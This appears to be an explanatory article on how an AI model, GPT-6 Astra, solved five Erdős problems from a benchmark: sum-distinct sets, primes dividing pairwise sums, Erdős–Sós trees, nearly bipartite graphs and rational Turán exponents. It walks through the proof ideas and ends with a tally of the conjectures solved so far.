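Later in September, after Epoch AI's announcement, Costa and Della Fiore posted a preprint that still called Erdős's conjecture open. Their bound holds for every sum-distinct set, so the disproof doesn't affect it.

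### From Conway and Guy to Bohman

John Conway and Richard Guy found a general recipe for better sets in 1967. It uses the sequence 0, 1, 2, 4, 7, 13, 24, 44, 84, 161, 309 and so on, in which each new term is twice the last one minus an earlier term. Subtracting each of the first *n* terms from the next term gives a set of *n* numbers. For *n* = 4, that gives 7 − 4, 7 − 2, 7 − 1 and 7 − 0, or {3, 5, 6, 7}. For *n* = 5, it gives {6, 9, 11, 12, 13}.

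For up to ten numbers, no set has a smaller maximum than the Conway–Guy set of the same size. The ratio *N*/2ⁿ falls from 0.44 for four numbers to 0.30 for ten and about 0.235 for forty.

Any sum-distinct set can be turned into a larger one with the same *N*/2ⁿ. Doubling every member and then including 1 as a new member gives a set with one more member and twice the maximum. Its sums are still distinct, because those without the 1 are different even numbers and those with it are different odd numbers. The smallest possible value of *N*/2ⁿ therefore never rises as *n* grows. Erdős conjectured that it stays above some positive constant.

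Tom Bohman proved in 1996 that the Conway–Guy recipe works for every *n*. In 1998 he published sets that reach a ratio of 0.22002, which was still the record in August 2026. These sets first improve on the Conway–Guy sets at 12 members, where the maximum is 1,159 instead of 1,164.

Notik (2026), in *Positive Dual Certificates for Real Separated Subset Sums*, helps to explain why these sets were hard to improve. Notik considers all sets whose subset sums come in the same order as those of a Conway–Guy set, allowing fractions as long as any two sums are at least 1 apart. Among these, the Conway–Guy set always has the smallest maximum, and no other set equals it. The proof for four numbers, *a* < *b* < *c* < *d*, takes one line of algebra:

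```text
d = (a + b − d) + (b + c − a − d) + 2 × (c − b) + 3 × (d − c)
```

This is true of any four numbers. For {3, 5, 6, 7}, all four brackets equal 1. Each bracket is the difference between two subset sums, so in any other set with the same order it is at least 1. So *d* is at least 1 + 1 + 2 + 3 = 7.

Notik proves the same for Bohman's sets. Small adjustments to either kind of set therefore cannot help, and the subset sums of a better set must be in a different order. For sets of up to eight numbers, allowing fractions doesn't help either, whatever the order of the subset sums.

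### The disproof, determinants and lattices

Astra proved that for every ε > 0 there are sum-distinct sets with *N* at most ε × 2ⁿ. Together with the doubling trick, this implies that the smallest possible ratio *N*/2ⁿ tends to zero as *n* grows. In DeVos's form, a sum-distinct set up to *N* can have arbitrarily many more members than the set of powers of two up to *N*.

Adamczewski and Bloom describe the argument only in outline. It uses linear algebra to construct a sequence of ever larger square matrices (tables of numbers) whose entries are fractions. Their determinants, which measure how much each matrix stretches or shrinks volume, tend to zero. The matrices also have special properties, not specified in the outline, that make it possible to turn them into large sum-distinct sets.

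While trying to understand the proof, Bloom reinterpreted it in terms of lattices, which he found more natural. A lattice is a regular grid of points, like the corners of the squares on graph paper but in any number of dimensions. The following example, which is much simpler than Astra's construction, shows a standard connection between lattices, determinants and subset sums.

If two subsets have the same sum, subtracting one from the other gives an equation in which each member has the coefficient −1, 0 or 1. For {1, 2, 3}, the equation is 1 + 2 − 3 = 0. The members of {3, 5, 6, 7} also satisfy equations, but these always need a larger coefficient somewhere:

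```text
2×3         − 6        = 0      coefficients ( 2, 0, −1,  0)
        5   − 2×6 + 7  = 0      coefficients ( 0, 1, −2,  1)
−3  + 2×5         − 7  = 0      coefficients (−1, 2,  0, −1)
```

Adding and subtracting copies of these three rows produces every equation of this kind with whole-number coefficients. The rows of coefficients form a lattice, and the set is sum-distinct because the lattice contains no nonzero point whose coordinates are all −1, 0 or 1.

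The lattice also determines the set. Deleting the first column of coefficients leaves a square matrix whose determinant is 3, apart from its sign. Deleting the second, third or fourth column instead gives 5, 6 or 7. These four values are the members of the set, so small determinants give small members.

Halving every coefficient turns these determinants into 3/8, 5/8, 6/8 and 7/8. In general, the largest becomes *N*/2ⁿ⁻¹, which is exactly 1 for the powers of two and about 0.44 for Bohman's sets. Disproving the conjecture means finding lattices that avoid all the forbidden points and for which this number tends to zero.

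These demands conflict because a lattice with a smaller determinant has more closely packed points, which makes it harder to avoid every point whose coordinates are all −1, 0 or 1. The lower bounds on *N* limit how closely the points can be packed.

### What "ineffective" means, and the remaining gap

Adamczewski and Bloom call Astra's proof ineffective because it shows that a suitable set exists for every ε but gives no upper limit on how many members the set needs. For ε = 0.01, the best lower bound implies that the set has at least about 6,400 members. As far as the proof shows, the smallest such set could have ten thousand members or too many to write down.

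They expected a little more work to remove this defect, and Notik reports that a researcher named Toledo has since done so. Toledo built on Bloom's lattice interpretation to make the step from matrices to sets effective, and constructed explicit sets with ratios below Bohman's. The smallest set has 1,701 members, the largest of which has 512 digits, and a ratio of 0.217967.

The sets improve on Bohman's 0.22002 by only about 1%, but they confirm by example that his ratio was not the limit. People may not have found such sets by experiment because exhaustive searches have only reached sets of ten numbers, and the Conway–Guy sets are optimal at every size up to ten.

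The upper and lower bounds are still far apart. The ratio *N*/2ⁿ can't fall faster than about 0.80/√*n*. For 1,701 members, this lower bound is 0.019, about an eleventh of the ratio Toledo achieved. The smallest ratio is now known to tend to zero, but it isn't known whether it does so nearly as fast as 1/√*n* or far more slowly.

In October, after the disproof in September, Hasratyan and Ruszinkó published a new proof of the best known lower bound. Their version is slightly stronger when *n* is odd, and they also gave a lower bound for the second-largest member. Such results can no longer lead to a proof of Erdős's conjecture, but they help to determine how badly it fails.

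### Many sums with few prime factors

In problem #126, we add every pair of numbers in a set of *n* positive whole numbers and list the primes that divide at least one of the sums. The problem is to find how short this list can be.

For {1, 2, 3, 4}, the sums are 3, 4, 5, 5, 6 and 7, and the list is 2, 3, 5 and 7. The set {1, 5, 7, 11} needs only two primes:

```text
1 + 5  =  6 = 2 × 3            5 + 7  = 12 = 2 × 2 × 3
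1 + 7  =  8 = 2 × 2 × 2        5 + 11 = 16 = 2 × 2 × 2 × 2
1 + 11 = 12 = 2 × 2 × 3        7 + 11 = 18 = 2 × 3 × 3
```

In their first joint paper, in 1934, Erdős and Turán proved that the number of primes is at least a constant times log *n*. Erdős later asked several times for a better bound, and the benchmark's conjecture is that the number of primes eventually exceeds every multiple of log *n*.

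In the other direction, the set {1, 2, …, *n*} gives an easy upper bound. All its sums are below 2*n*, so only primes below 2*n* can divide them, and there are about 2*n*/log(2*n*) such primes. For *n* = 10, they are the eight primes from 2 to 19.

### Erdős and Turán's halving argument

The old bound has a short proof, given here in a slightly sharpened form. It works by discarding members until each odd prime on the list is harmless, then showing that at most two members can remain.

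1. Take an odd prime *p* from the list. Divide each member by *p* as often as possible, and look at the remainder that the result leaves on division by *p*. Put members with a remainder below *p*/2 in one group and those with a remainder above *p*/2 in another. Keep the larger group. In {1, 5, 7, 11} with *p* = 3, the groups are {1, 7} and {5, 11}.
2. Two remainders from the same group never add up to a multiple of *p*. Both are below *p*/2, so that they add up to less than *p*, or both are above it, so that they add up to between *p* and 2*p*. It follows that any power of *p* that divides the sum of two members in the group also divides each of the two members.
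3. Do the same for every other odd prime on the list, each time keeping at least half of the members. If there are *q* odd primes and the set had more than 2^(*q* + 1) members, at least three are left at the end.
4. Now consider the sum of any two remaining members, and divide it by 2 until it is odd. By step 2, the resulting odd number divides both members.
5. The remaining members must all contain the same number of factors 2. If *a* contained fewer than *b*, then *a* + *b* would contain exactly as many as *a*. Together with step 4, this would mean that *a* + *b* divides *a*, which is impossible because *a* + *b* is larger.
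6. Divide these shared factors out, so that at least three different odd numbers are left. Two of them leave the same remainder on division by 4, so their sum is 2*m* for some odd *m*. By step 4, *m* divides both numbers, so neither is smaller than *m*. But they add up to 2*m*, so both equal *m*, which contradicts the fact that they are different.

The set therefore has at most 2^(*q* + 1) members. Any three whole numbers include two whose sum is even, so the prime 2 is also on the list for sets of three or more. If the list has *k* primes in all, the set has at most 2*ᵏ* members, so *k* is at least log₂ *n*. With two primes, the limit is four members, and {1, 5, 7, 11} reaches it.

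The halving argument alone cannot give a better bound than log *n*. It uses each prime only to split the members into two groups, and about log₂ *n* such splits are enough to separate any *n* numbers from one another. A better bound requires more information about the sums.

In early 2026 mathematicians were still using the method and getting a bound of the same order. *Erdős–Turán Theorem and Eulerian Integers* (2026) extends the theorem to Eulerian integers, the numbers *a* + *b*ω where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and ω is a complex cube root of 1. The paper shows that a set of *n* such numbers needs more than log₂(*n* − 1) − log₂ 18 primes.

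### From log *n* to √*n*

Astra found three proofs that the number of primes is at least a constant times a power of *n*, with exponents 1/8, 1/3 and 1/2. Any positive exponent settles the conjecture, because every such power eventually outgrows every multiple of log *n*.

The three exponents still give very different bounds, as the table shows for a set of 10²⁴ numbers. The table omits constant factors, so only the relative sizes are meaningful.

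| Bound | Order of growth | Value for *n* = 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| Erdős and Turán's lower bound | log₂ *n* | 80 |
| Astra, first exponent | *n*^(1/8) | 1,000 |
| Astra, second exponent | *n*^(1/3) | 100 million |
| Astra, third exponent | *n*^(1/2) | 1 trillion |
| Upper bound from {1, 2, …, *n*} | *n*/log *n* | 2 × 10²² |

Adamczewski and Bloom describe all three proofs as elementary and reasonably short, but their paper states the results without the steps. Older work on equations whose terms have few prime factors shows what kind of information such a proof must use.

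In 1988 Erdős, Stewart and Tijdeman studied the equation *x* + *y* = *z* when only primes from a fixed list may divide *x*, *y* and *z*. They showed that for some lists of *s* primes, the equation has more than exp(√(*s*/log *s*)) solutions in positive whole numbers with no common factor. This bound grows faster than any power of *s*.

Multiplying each solution by a suitable number gives *y* the same value, *M*, in all of them. Subtracting 1 from each new *x* then gives a huge set of numbers *a* for which *a* + 1 and *a* + 1 + *M* have prime factors only from the list. A bound like √*n* is therefore false if one considers only the sums of each member with two fixed numbers. Any proof of Astra's theorem must use the sums of many different pairs within the set.

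A large gap also remains for #126, between √*n* and *n*/log *n*. The website primereboot's January 2026 copy of Bloom's page on the problem includes a remark by Erdős that nobody had proved that the smallest number of primes grows more slowly than *n*/log *n*, but that perhaps nobody had seriously tried. Astra's theorem leaves that question open, so the set {1, 2, …, *n*} could still be the best possible up to a constant factor, although {1, 5, 7, 11} shows that it is not always the best for small *n*.

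## The solutions in graph theory: problems 74, 548 and 571

GPT-6 Astra's other three results, the disproof of #74 and the proofs of #548 and #571, are about graphs.

A graph consists of points, called vertices, and edges, each of which joins two vertices. This one has five vertices and five edges:

```text
a --- b
|     |
d --- c --- e
```

Two vertices are neighbours if an edge joins them, and the degree of a vertex is its number of neighbours. Here *c* has degree 3 and *e* has degree 1. Every edge has two ends, so the degrees always add up to twice the number of edges.

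The vertices *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* form a cycle, a closed route that visits no vertex twice. A tree is a connected graph without cycles. Deleting the edge between *a* and *b* would turn the example into a tree. A leaf is a vertex of degree 1 in a tree.

A colouring gives every vertex a colour so that neighbours have different colours. A graph's chromatic number is the smallest number of colours that allows this. The example needs two, one for *a* and *c* and the other for *b*, *d* and *e*. A graph that needs at most two colours is called bipartite. Two colours have to alternate around a cycle, which is impossible if the cycle has an odd number of vertices. A graph is bipartite exactly when it has no such odd cycle.

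### Problem 548: how many edges force every tree

The Erdős–Sós conjecture is that every graph with *n* vertices and more than (*k* − 2)*n*/2 edges contains every tree with *k* vertices. The condition on edges means that the average degree is greater than *k* − 2. Here *k* always counts the tree's vertices, though some authors use it for the number of edges.

The smallest cases are easy to check:

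- **Two vertices.** The only tree is a single edge, and the condition is that the graph has more than 0 edges.
- **Three vertices.** The only tree is a path of two edges. If no two edges shared a vertex, *n* vertices would have room for at most *n*/2 edges. With more than *n*/2, two edges must meet and form the path.
- **Four vertices.** The condition is more than *n* edges, and there are two trees, a star with three leaves and a path of three edges. In a graph without the star, every degree is at most 2, so there are at most *n* edges. In a graph without the path, every connected piece is a triangle, a star or a single vertex. None of these has more edges than vertices, so again there are at most *n* edges.

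The bound for four vertices cannot be lower, because a graph made of separate triangles has exactly *n* edges and contains no tree with four vertices, since each triangle has only three. The same argument works for larger *k*, using separate groups of *k* − 1 vertices with all possible edges inside each group.

It is easy to prove that twice as many edges are enough, so the difficulty was to remove the factor of 2. Suppose a graph has more than (*k* − 2)*n* edges, and we repeatedly delete any vertex of degree *k* − 2 or less. Each deletion removes at most *k* − 2 edges, so some edges must remain. Every remaining vertex then has at least *k* − 1 neighbours, so we can build the tree one vertex at a time, because an unused neighbour is always available.

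Erdős and Vera Sós proposed the conjecture in 1962, according to *Number of edges to force all trees*, an entry in Fan Chung's online collection of Erdős's graph problems. The conjecture generalises a theorem about paths that Erdős and Tibor Gallai proved in 1959. Wood (2026), in *The Erdős–Sós Theorem*, lists dozens of later papers on approximate versions of the conjecture and on particular kinds of trees and graphs.

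In the 1990s Miklós Ajtai, János Komlós, Miklós Simonovits and Endre Szemerédi announced a proof for all sufficiently large trees. Simonovits presented the result in a 2015 lecture, *Stability method and the exact solution of the Erdős-T. Sós conjecture*. As far as Wood knows, the four have never written out the full proof, which is long and complicated.

### The counting proof

Astra's proof is short and needs no advanced theory. The version below follows Wood's exposition but counts failures instead of successes, as in Frederickson's *Erdős-Sós via random cyclic orderings* (2026).

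Take a graph with *n* vertices and *m* edges. A marked ordering is an ordering of its vertices with one neighbour of the first vertex marked. There are 2*m* ways to choose an edge and make one end the first vertex and the other the marked neighbour. The *n* − 1 vertices after the first can be in any order, so there are 2*m*(*n* − 1)! marked orderings.

Let *T* be a tree with *k* vertices, with one vertex chosen as the root. A marked ordering is good for *T* if the vertices from the first to the marked one contain a copy of *T* with its root at the first vertex, and bad otherwise. The central claim is that every graph has at most (*k* − 2)*n*! bad marked orderings.

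The conjecture follows at once. If the graph contains no copy of *T*, every marked ordering is bad, so:

```text
2m × (n − 1)!  ≤  (k − 2) × n!
           2m  ≤  (k − 2) × n
            m  ≤  (k − 2) × n / 2
```

A graph with more edges than this must therefore contain *T*.

For example, the path *a*–*b*–*c* has three vertices and two edges, so it has 2 × 2 × 2! = 8 marked orderings. If *T* is a three-vertex path rooted at one end, then by the claim at most (3 − 2) × 3! = 6 of these are bad, so at least two are good.

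| Order | Possible marks | Good for *T* |
|---|---|---|
| *a*, *b*, *c* | *b* | None |
| *a*, *c*, *b* | *b* | *b* |
| *b*, *a*, *c* | *a* or *c* | None |
| *b*, *c*, *a* | *c* or *a* | None |
| *c*, *a*, *b* | *b* | *b* |
| *c*, *b*, *a* | *b* | None |

Exactly two are good.

The proof of the claim starts with the smallest tree and works upwards. If *T* is a single edge, the first vertex and the marked one already form a copy of *T*, so no marked ordering is bad. This agrees with the claim, since (2 − 2)*n*! = 0. For a larger tree, the argument depends on whether the root is a leaf.

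**The root is a leaf.** Remove the root, and make its neighbour the root of the remaining tree, *T*′. This tree has *k* − 1 vertices, so at most (*k* − 3)*n*! marked orderings are bad for it. Take those that are good for *T*′ and, for each order of the vertices, set aside the one with the earliest mark. This sets aside at most *n*! of them. In each of the others, the vertices before the marked vertex *vᵢ* already contain a copy of *T*′ with its root at *v*₁. Reverse the order of the vertices from *v*₁ to *vᵢ*, and mark *v*₁:

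```text
before:   v1  v2  ...  vi    then the rest     (vi marked)
after:    vi  ...  v2  v1    then the rest     (v1 marked)
```

The edge between *vᵢ* and *v*₁ adds the missing leaf to *T*′, so the new marked ordering is good for *T*. Reversing the same vertices again restores the original, so different marked orderings never give the same result. Therefore at most *n*! fewer marked orderings are good for *T* than for *T*′, and at most (*k* − 3)*n*! + *n*! = (*k* − 2)*n*! are bad for *T*.

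**The root is not a leaf.** Split *T* at the root into two smaller trees, *T*₁ and *T*₂, that have only the root in common. If they have *k*₁ and *k*₂ vertices, then *k*₁ + *k*₂ = *k* + 1. For each order of the vertices, let *vⱼ* be the earliest mark that is good for *T*₁. The marked orderings that are bad for *T* fall into three groups:

1. The mark comes before *vⱼ*, or no such *vⱼ* exists. Then the marked ordering is also bad for *T*₁, so this group has at most (*k*₁ − 2)*n*! members.
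2. The mark is *vⱼ* itself. This happens at most once for each order, so at most *n*! times.
3. The mark *vᵢ* comes after *vⱼ*. Move the vertices from *v*₂ to *vⱼ* to just behind *vᵢ*:

```text
before:   v1  [v2 ... vj]  vj+1 ... vi    then the rest
after:    v1  vj+1 ... vi  [v2 ... vj]    then the rest
```

The new marked ordering is bad for *T*₂. If it were good, the vertices *v*₁, *vⱼ*₊₁, …, *vᵢ* would contain a copy of *T*₂. This copy and the copy of *T*₁ in *v*₁, …, *vⱼ* would together form a copy of *T*, which is impossible because the original ordering was bad for *T*.

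The move is also reversible, because the moved vertices start right behind the mark and end at the first vertex that would be a good mark for *T*₁ if they stood directly behind *v*₁. So the third group has at most (*k*₂ − 2)*n*! members. The three limits add up to (*k*₁ + *k*₂ − 3)*n*! = (*k* − 2)*n*!, which completes the proof.

*The Erdős–Sós Conjecture* (2026), a visual exposition, points out that the proof uses only the total of the degrees, not their distribution. Building a tree step by step can get stuck at a vertex with few neighbours, so the easy argument has to delete such vertices first. The counting proof avoids this problem by comparing different orderings of the whole graph.

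### Shorter proofs and extensions of #548

Bloom posted an explanation of the proof on his website, and other mathematicians began to build on it within weeks. Frederickson lists eight papers and manuscripts that explain, simplify or extend the method. Several contain complete proofs of one or two pages, so confidence in the theorem no longer depends on Lean or the wording of the Lean statement.

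In *A short proof of the Erdős–Sós Conjecture*, Riordan and Scott (2026) recast the argument in terms of probability. They remove a leaf from the tree and put the graph's vertices in random order. They then count the edges that run from the first vertex to a vertex behind a copy of the smaller tree. Any such edge supplies the missing leaf. If the graph has average degree *d*, the expected number of these edges is at least *d* − *k* + 2, which is positive when *d* > *k* − 2.

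They also determined which graphs have average degree exactly *k* − 2 and still avoid the tree. If the tree is a star, these are the graphs in which every vertex has degree *k* − 2. For any other tree, the only such graphs are the separate groups of *k* − 1 vertices described above.

Wood applies the theorem to a graph with *c*(*k* − 2) + 2 vertices, in which every two vertices are joined by an edge and each edge has one of *c* colours. Some colour then contains any given tree with *k* vertices, because otherwise the colours together would have too few edges to cover all the pairs. With two colours and a tree of four vertices, the formula gives 6, so among any six people, someone knows three of the others or someone does not know any of three others. Erdős and Ronald Graham had asked for a slightly weaker bound in the 1970s.

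Other extensions concern directed graphs, whose edges are arrows. In a paper published in 2013, Louigi Addario-Berry and four colleagues conjectured that every antidirected tree with *k* vertices appears in any directed graph with an average of more than *k* − 2 outgoing arrows per vertex. In an antidirected tree, the arrows at each vertex either all point in or all point out. Riordan and Scott proved the conjecture with very minor changes to the argument for #548. Santos, Stein and Williams had proved it independently a few days earlier, and Astra and Frederickson also found proofs.

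The restriction to antidirected trees is necessary in general, because if all arrows run from one half of the vertices to the other, no arrow can follow another. But Astra proved that every directed tree appears if each vertex has as many incoming as outgoing arrows. Dhruv Mubayi and Jacques Verstraëte announced this result. Even the case of a one-way path was new. Mathematicians could previously guarantee only a path whose length was a constant multiple of *d*/log *d*, where *d* is the average number of outgoing arrows per vertex.

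Astra also proved Kalai's conjecture, which extends #548 to hypergraphs, where an edge can join more than two vertices. Partial results on that conjecture date to 1987. Frederickson gives a simpler proof and describes the graphs for which the bound is exact.

### Problem 74: nearly bipartite graphs

A graph is close to bipartite if deleting a few edges makes it bipartite. Problem #74 is whether an infinite graph can need infinitely many colours even though all its finite parts are close to bipartite.

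A function *f*(*n*) sets how many edges may be deleted from a part with *n* vertices. If *f* never exceeded some fixed number, deleting that many edges would make the whole graph bipartite, so the graph would need only finitely many colours. Erdős, András Hajnal and Endre Szemerédi therefore considered functions that tend to infinity. In 1982 they conjectured that for every such function, however slowly it grows, some graph with infinite chromatic number stays within the limit. Erdős offered $500 for a proof and $250 for a counterexample. *Almost-bipartite graphs with infinite chromatic number*, another entry in Chung's collection, lists only the $250 figure.

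They had good reasons to expect this. Erdős had shown in 1959 that a graph can need any number of colours even if it has no short cycles, so that all its small parts are bipartite. In a bipartite graph, at least half of the vertices can be chosen so that no two are neighbours. Erdős, Hajnal and Szemerédi proved that, for any fraction below half, there is a graph with infinite chromatic number in which every finite part has at least that fraction of its vertices in such a set (a result also mentioned in *Any graph with many large independent sets is almost bipartite*). In 1982 Vojtěch Rödl proved their conjecture for the case where *f*(*n*) is a fixed percentage of *n*, however small. It seemed plausible that better constructions would work for functions that grow more slowly.

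One warning sign came from graphs that need uncountably many colours, more than there are whole numbers. Erdős and colleagues noted that the number of deletions needed in the *n*-vertex parts of such a graph cannot always stay below a small enough multiple of *n*. One can remove odd cycles from the graph one after another while its chromatic number stays uncountable, and infinitely many of these cycles must have the same length, *L*. Each separate odd cycle requires at least one deletion, so parts with *n* vertices can require about *n*/*L* deletions. This argument does not work for countably many colours, because the odd cycles could keep getting longer.

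Astra disproved the conjecture. There is a function *f* that tends to infinity such that every graph within its limit needs at most three colours. This bound cannot be lowered, because a long enough odd cycle stays within the limit and needs three colours.

The Lean proof establishes only that some such function exists. Adamczewski and Bloom read the argument and find that it appears to work when *f*(*n*) is about log *n*/log log *n*. The table shows how strict this is for a part with one million vertices, ignoring constant factors.

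| Deletions allowed, *f*(*n*) | For *n* = 1,000,000 | Can the graph need infinitely many colours? |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of *n* | 10,000 | Yes (Rödl) |
| √*n* | 1,000 | Not settled by either result |
| log *n*/log log *n* | About 5 | No (Astra) |

The disproof therefore leaves a wide gap between these functions, and nobody appears to have found where in that gap the answer changes from no to yes.

### A chain of subgraphs and a third colour

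The proof first reduces the problem to finite graphs. By a standard theorem, an infinite graph can be coloured with three colours if all its finite parts can.

It then considers a chain of graphs that starts with the original graph, *G*₀. Deleting a few edges from each graph *Gₖ*₋₁ gives the next, *Gₖ*. The shortest odd cycles disappear first, and *Gₖ* has none up to a length proportional to *k*. A finite graph has no cycle longer than its number of vertices, so some graph in the chain has no odd cycles. That graph is bipartite and needs only two colours.

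A simple count shows why a few deletions can remove all the short odd cycles. If *f*(*n*) is exactly log *n*/log log *n*, four odd cycles of length 101 or less with no edges in common would cover at most 404 vertices and require at least four deletions. But *f*(404) is about 3.35, so there can be at most three such cycles. If we choose as many as possible, every other short odd cycle shares an edge with one of them. Deleting all the edges of the chosen cycles, at most 303, therefore destroys every short odd cycle, even in a graph with billions of vertices.

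The rest of the proof goes back up the chain and restores the deleted edges. A restored edge is a problem if both its ends have the same colour. Giving one end the third colour fixes a single edge, but after several repairs, two neighbours might both have the third colour. The proof avoids this by controlling where the third colour appears.

Adamczewski and Bloom describe this gluing step only in outline, but a standard device shows how such control is possible. The vertices at a given small distance from a vertex *x* form a layer. No edge joins two vertices in the same layer, because it would close a short odd cycle. The whole layer can therefore have the third colour. Inside it, one can then swap the other two colours without affecting anything outside:

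```text
distance from x:     0  1  2  3  4  5  6
original colours:    1  2  1  2  1  2  1
after the swap:      2  1  2  1  3  2  1
```

This changes the colour of *x* from 1 to 2 and keeps the third colour four steps away. The recolouring works only if the graph has no short odd cycles and no other vertices of the third colour are in the way, so the proof has to account for both.

No later paper on this disproof seems to have appeared by early December. The evidence that it is correct is the Lean proof and Bloom's informal account.

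### Problem 571: which growth rates are possible

The quantity in #713 is the extremal number ex(*n*; *G*), the largest number of edges that a graph with *n* vertices can have without containing *G*. For a triangle, it is about *n*²/4. The best graph has two equal groups of vertices, with every edge between the groups and none inside them. In *Extremal Problems in Graph Theory*, Erdős credits Pál Turán with solving the problem in 1940 for all complete graphs, in which every two vertices are joined by an edge.

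If *G* is not bipartite, the extremal number is always roughly proportional to *n*². For a bipartite *G* it grows more slowly, and often nobody knows how fast. *A proof of the rational exponents conjecture* (Conlon, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the growth rate is still unknown for the cycle with eight vertices, for example. Erdős and Simonovits therefore asked which growth rates can occur. They conjectured that for every fraction α from 1 up to 2, some bipartite graph has an extremal number between two constant multiples of *n*^α.

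A star has exponent 1. If a graph on *n* vertices contains no star with *s* edges, every vertex has degree at most *s* − 1, so the graph has at most (*s* − 1)*n*/2 edges.

The cycle with four vertices has the exponent 3/2. If a graph contains no such cycle, two vertices never have more than one common neighbour. Suppose that every vertex has *d* neighbours. Each vertex is then the common neighbour of *d*(*d* − 1)/2 pairs, and no pair can occur twice:

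```text
n × d(d − 1)/2  ≤  n(n − 1)/2
      d(d − 1)  ≤  n − 1
```

So *d* is at most about √*n*, and the graph has at most about *n*^(3/2)/2 edges. Graphs built from finite projective planes come within a constant factor of this bound. The smallest such plane has seven points and seven lines, with three points on each line. Its graph has 14 vertices, one for each point and each line, and 21 edges, which join each point to the lines that pass through it. The graph contains no cycle with four vertices, because two points never share two lines.

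Before Astra's proof, mathematicians had confirmed the conjecture for several infinite families of fractions. Conlon and colleagues mention all exponents 1 + *a*/*b* with *b* greater than *a*², and all exponents 2 − *a*/*b* with *b* at least (*a* − 1)². *Rational Turán exponents of a single k-uniform hypergraph* (2026) adds the exponents 2 − *a*/*b* where *b* is one more or one less than a multiple of *a*. The exponent 11/8, which equals both 1 + 3/8 and 2 − 5/8, is outside all three.

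Mathematicians also solved easier versions. In 2018, Boris Bukh and David Conlon published a proof that every fraction occurs if one may forbid several graphs at once. In August 2026, *On the Generalized Rational Exponents Conjecture* proved a version that counts copies of a chosen graph instead of edges. The original conjecture was still open then.

### One construction for every fraction

Bloom considered Astra's proof of #571 the most difficult of the five and expected it to take some time to understand. In October, Conlon and seven other mathematicians published a complete account of the proof. Several of them had developed the methods it builds on.

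The proof builds complicated graphs from simple ones by repeating a single operation. The operation starts with a connected bipartite graph *H* and a whole number *k*, unrelated to the *k* used for trees. It replaces every edge of *H* with a path of *k* edges. It then adds two new vertices, *x* and *y*, and joins *x* to every original vertex in one colour class and *y* to every original vertex in the other. The result is *Hₖ*.

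If *H* is a star with centre *c* and three leaves and *k* is 1, the edges of the star stay as they are, and *Hₖ* looks like this:

```text
            p
         /     \
x --- c --- q --- y
         \     /
            s
```

The main theorem is that if the extremal number of *H* is at most a constant times *n*^β, then that of *Hₖ* is at most a constant times *n* to the power

```text
1 + 1/(k + 2 − β)
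```

The star has β = 1, so *k* = 1 gives 1 + 1/2 = 3/2, the exponent of the four-vertex cycle in the drawing.

Two steps with *k* = 2 lead to the exponent 11/8:

```text
star                 1
first step           1 + 1/(4 − 1)    =  4/3
second step          1 + 1/(4 − 4/3)  =  11/8
```

Every other fraction between 1 and 2 can be reached in the same way. Working backwards from the target 1 + *a*/*b* gives the steps. The exponent before the last step must have been *k* + 2 − *b*/*a*, and some positive whole number *k* puts this between 1 and 2. Its denominator is at most *a*, which is smaller than *b*, so the denominators keep shrinking until the exponent is 1, which is the exponent of the star.

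### Why the exponents are exact

The proof needs a matching lower bound, which comes from earlier work by Bukh and Conlon. Bukh and Conlon use random polynomials over finite number systems to decide which vertices to join. The resulting graphs have enough edges and do not contain the forbidden graph if the initial star has enough leaves.

The upper bound remained to be proved. Suppose a graph has far more edges than the theorem allows and every vertex has *d* neighbours. The aim is to show that it contains a copy of *Hₖ*.

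1. The graph has roughly *n* × *d*^(*k* + 2) paths of *k* + 2 edges, but only about *n*² pairs of vertices to serve as their ends. Some pair, *u* and *v*, is therefore connected by at least about *d*^(*k* + 2)/*n* of these paths. Because of the large number of edges, this is far more than *d*^β.
2. Each of these paths goes from *u* to one of its neighbours, then through *k* edges to a neighbour of *v*, and finally to *v*. Make a new graph from the neighbours of *u* and *v*, with one edge for each path.
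3. The new graph has at most 2*d* vertices and far more than *d*^β edges, so it must contain *H*.
4. Replace each edge of this copy of *H* with the middle part of its path, and add *u* and *v* as the two extra vertices. The result is a copy of *Hₖ*.

For *k* = 1, this is a classical argument by Erdős and Simonovits. For larger *k*, the paths might cross, and then the last step does not give a proper copy of *Hₖ*. The same difficulty had blocked earlier attempts to go from several forbidden graphs to one.

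The proof handles it in two cases. If most pairs of vertices have only a few short paths between them, one can select many paths whose middle parts do not cross, and the four steps work. If many pairs have a large number of short paths between them, those paths give enough alternative routes to build a copy of *Hₖ* directly. The second case adapts a technique that Conlon, Oliver Janzer and Joonkyung Lee published in 2021, which added one extra vertex instead of two.

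Mathematicians had been trying to prove stronger statements. Dong Yeap Kang, Jaehoon Kim and Hong Liu, for instance, conjectured how putting a new vertex in the middle of every edge, without adding *x* and *y*, changes the exponent. They showed that their conjecture would imply the rational exponents conjecture. Astra's proof uses a variant with the two extra vertices, which is easier to prove and still reaches every fraction. The conjecture of Kang, Kim and Liu is still open, as is a related one by Bukh and Conlon about graphs made from copies of a tree.

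The proof also does not settle the converse question in #713, whether every exponent that occurs is a fraction. In November, *Rational Turán exponents of a single k-uniform hypergraph* extended the theorem on #571 to hypergraphs for part of the possible range of exponents.

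## Solutions from outside the benchmark and the problem of training data

When Epoch AI published its first results on 1 September 2026, 63 of the 68 conjectures were still open. Eight weeks later, only 51 were. Models trained after a solution is published may have seen it.

### The 17 solved conjectures

Epoch AI lists every conjecture that anyone has solved, with or without AI. By 29 October the list had 17 conjectures, grouped by whether the solution came from the benchmark run, Epoch AI's additional attempts or elsewhere.

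| Origin | Conjecture | Result | Solver | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark run | #74 | Disproved | GPT-6 Astra | Announced 1 September |
| Benchmark run | #126 | Proved | GPT-6 Astra | Announced 1 September |
| Additional attempts | #1 | Disproved | GPT-6 Astra | Announced 1 September |
| Additional attempts | #548 | Proved | GPT-6 Astra | Announced 1 September |
| Additional attempts | #571 | Proved | GPT-6 Astra | Announced 1 September |
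| Later solutions, many from outside Epoch AI | 12 others | Proved or disproved | In many cases, an unnamed OpenAI model | Between 1 September and 29 October |

Many of the later solutions come from the more than 700 mathematical papers that OpenAI published on 6 October. Epoch AI's benchmark page has a row for each of the 17 conjectures, with links to the Lean proofs and papers from that release. For most other outside solutions, the page refers readers to Bloom's website.

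The 17 solutions have not all passed the same test. Comparator accepted Astra's five Lean proofs as proofs of the benchmark's own statements. Epoch AI does not require this of outside solutions, so some of the 17 may have only a written proof.

Epoch AI updates the list by hand, and on 23 November the latest version was still the one from 29 October, so the figure of 17 is a minimum for early December. OpenAI announced further results on 26 October, including a proof of the Kakeya conjecture about rotating needles, but that problem is not among the 68.

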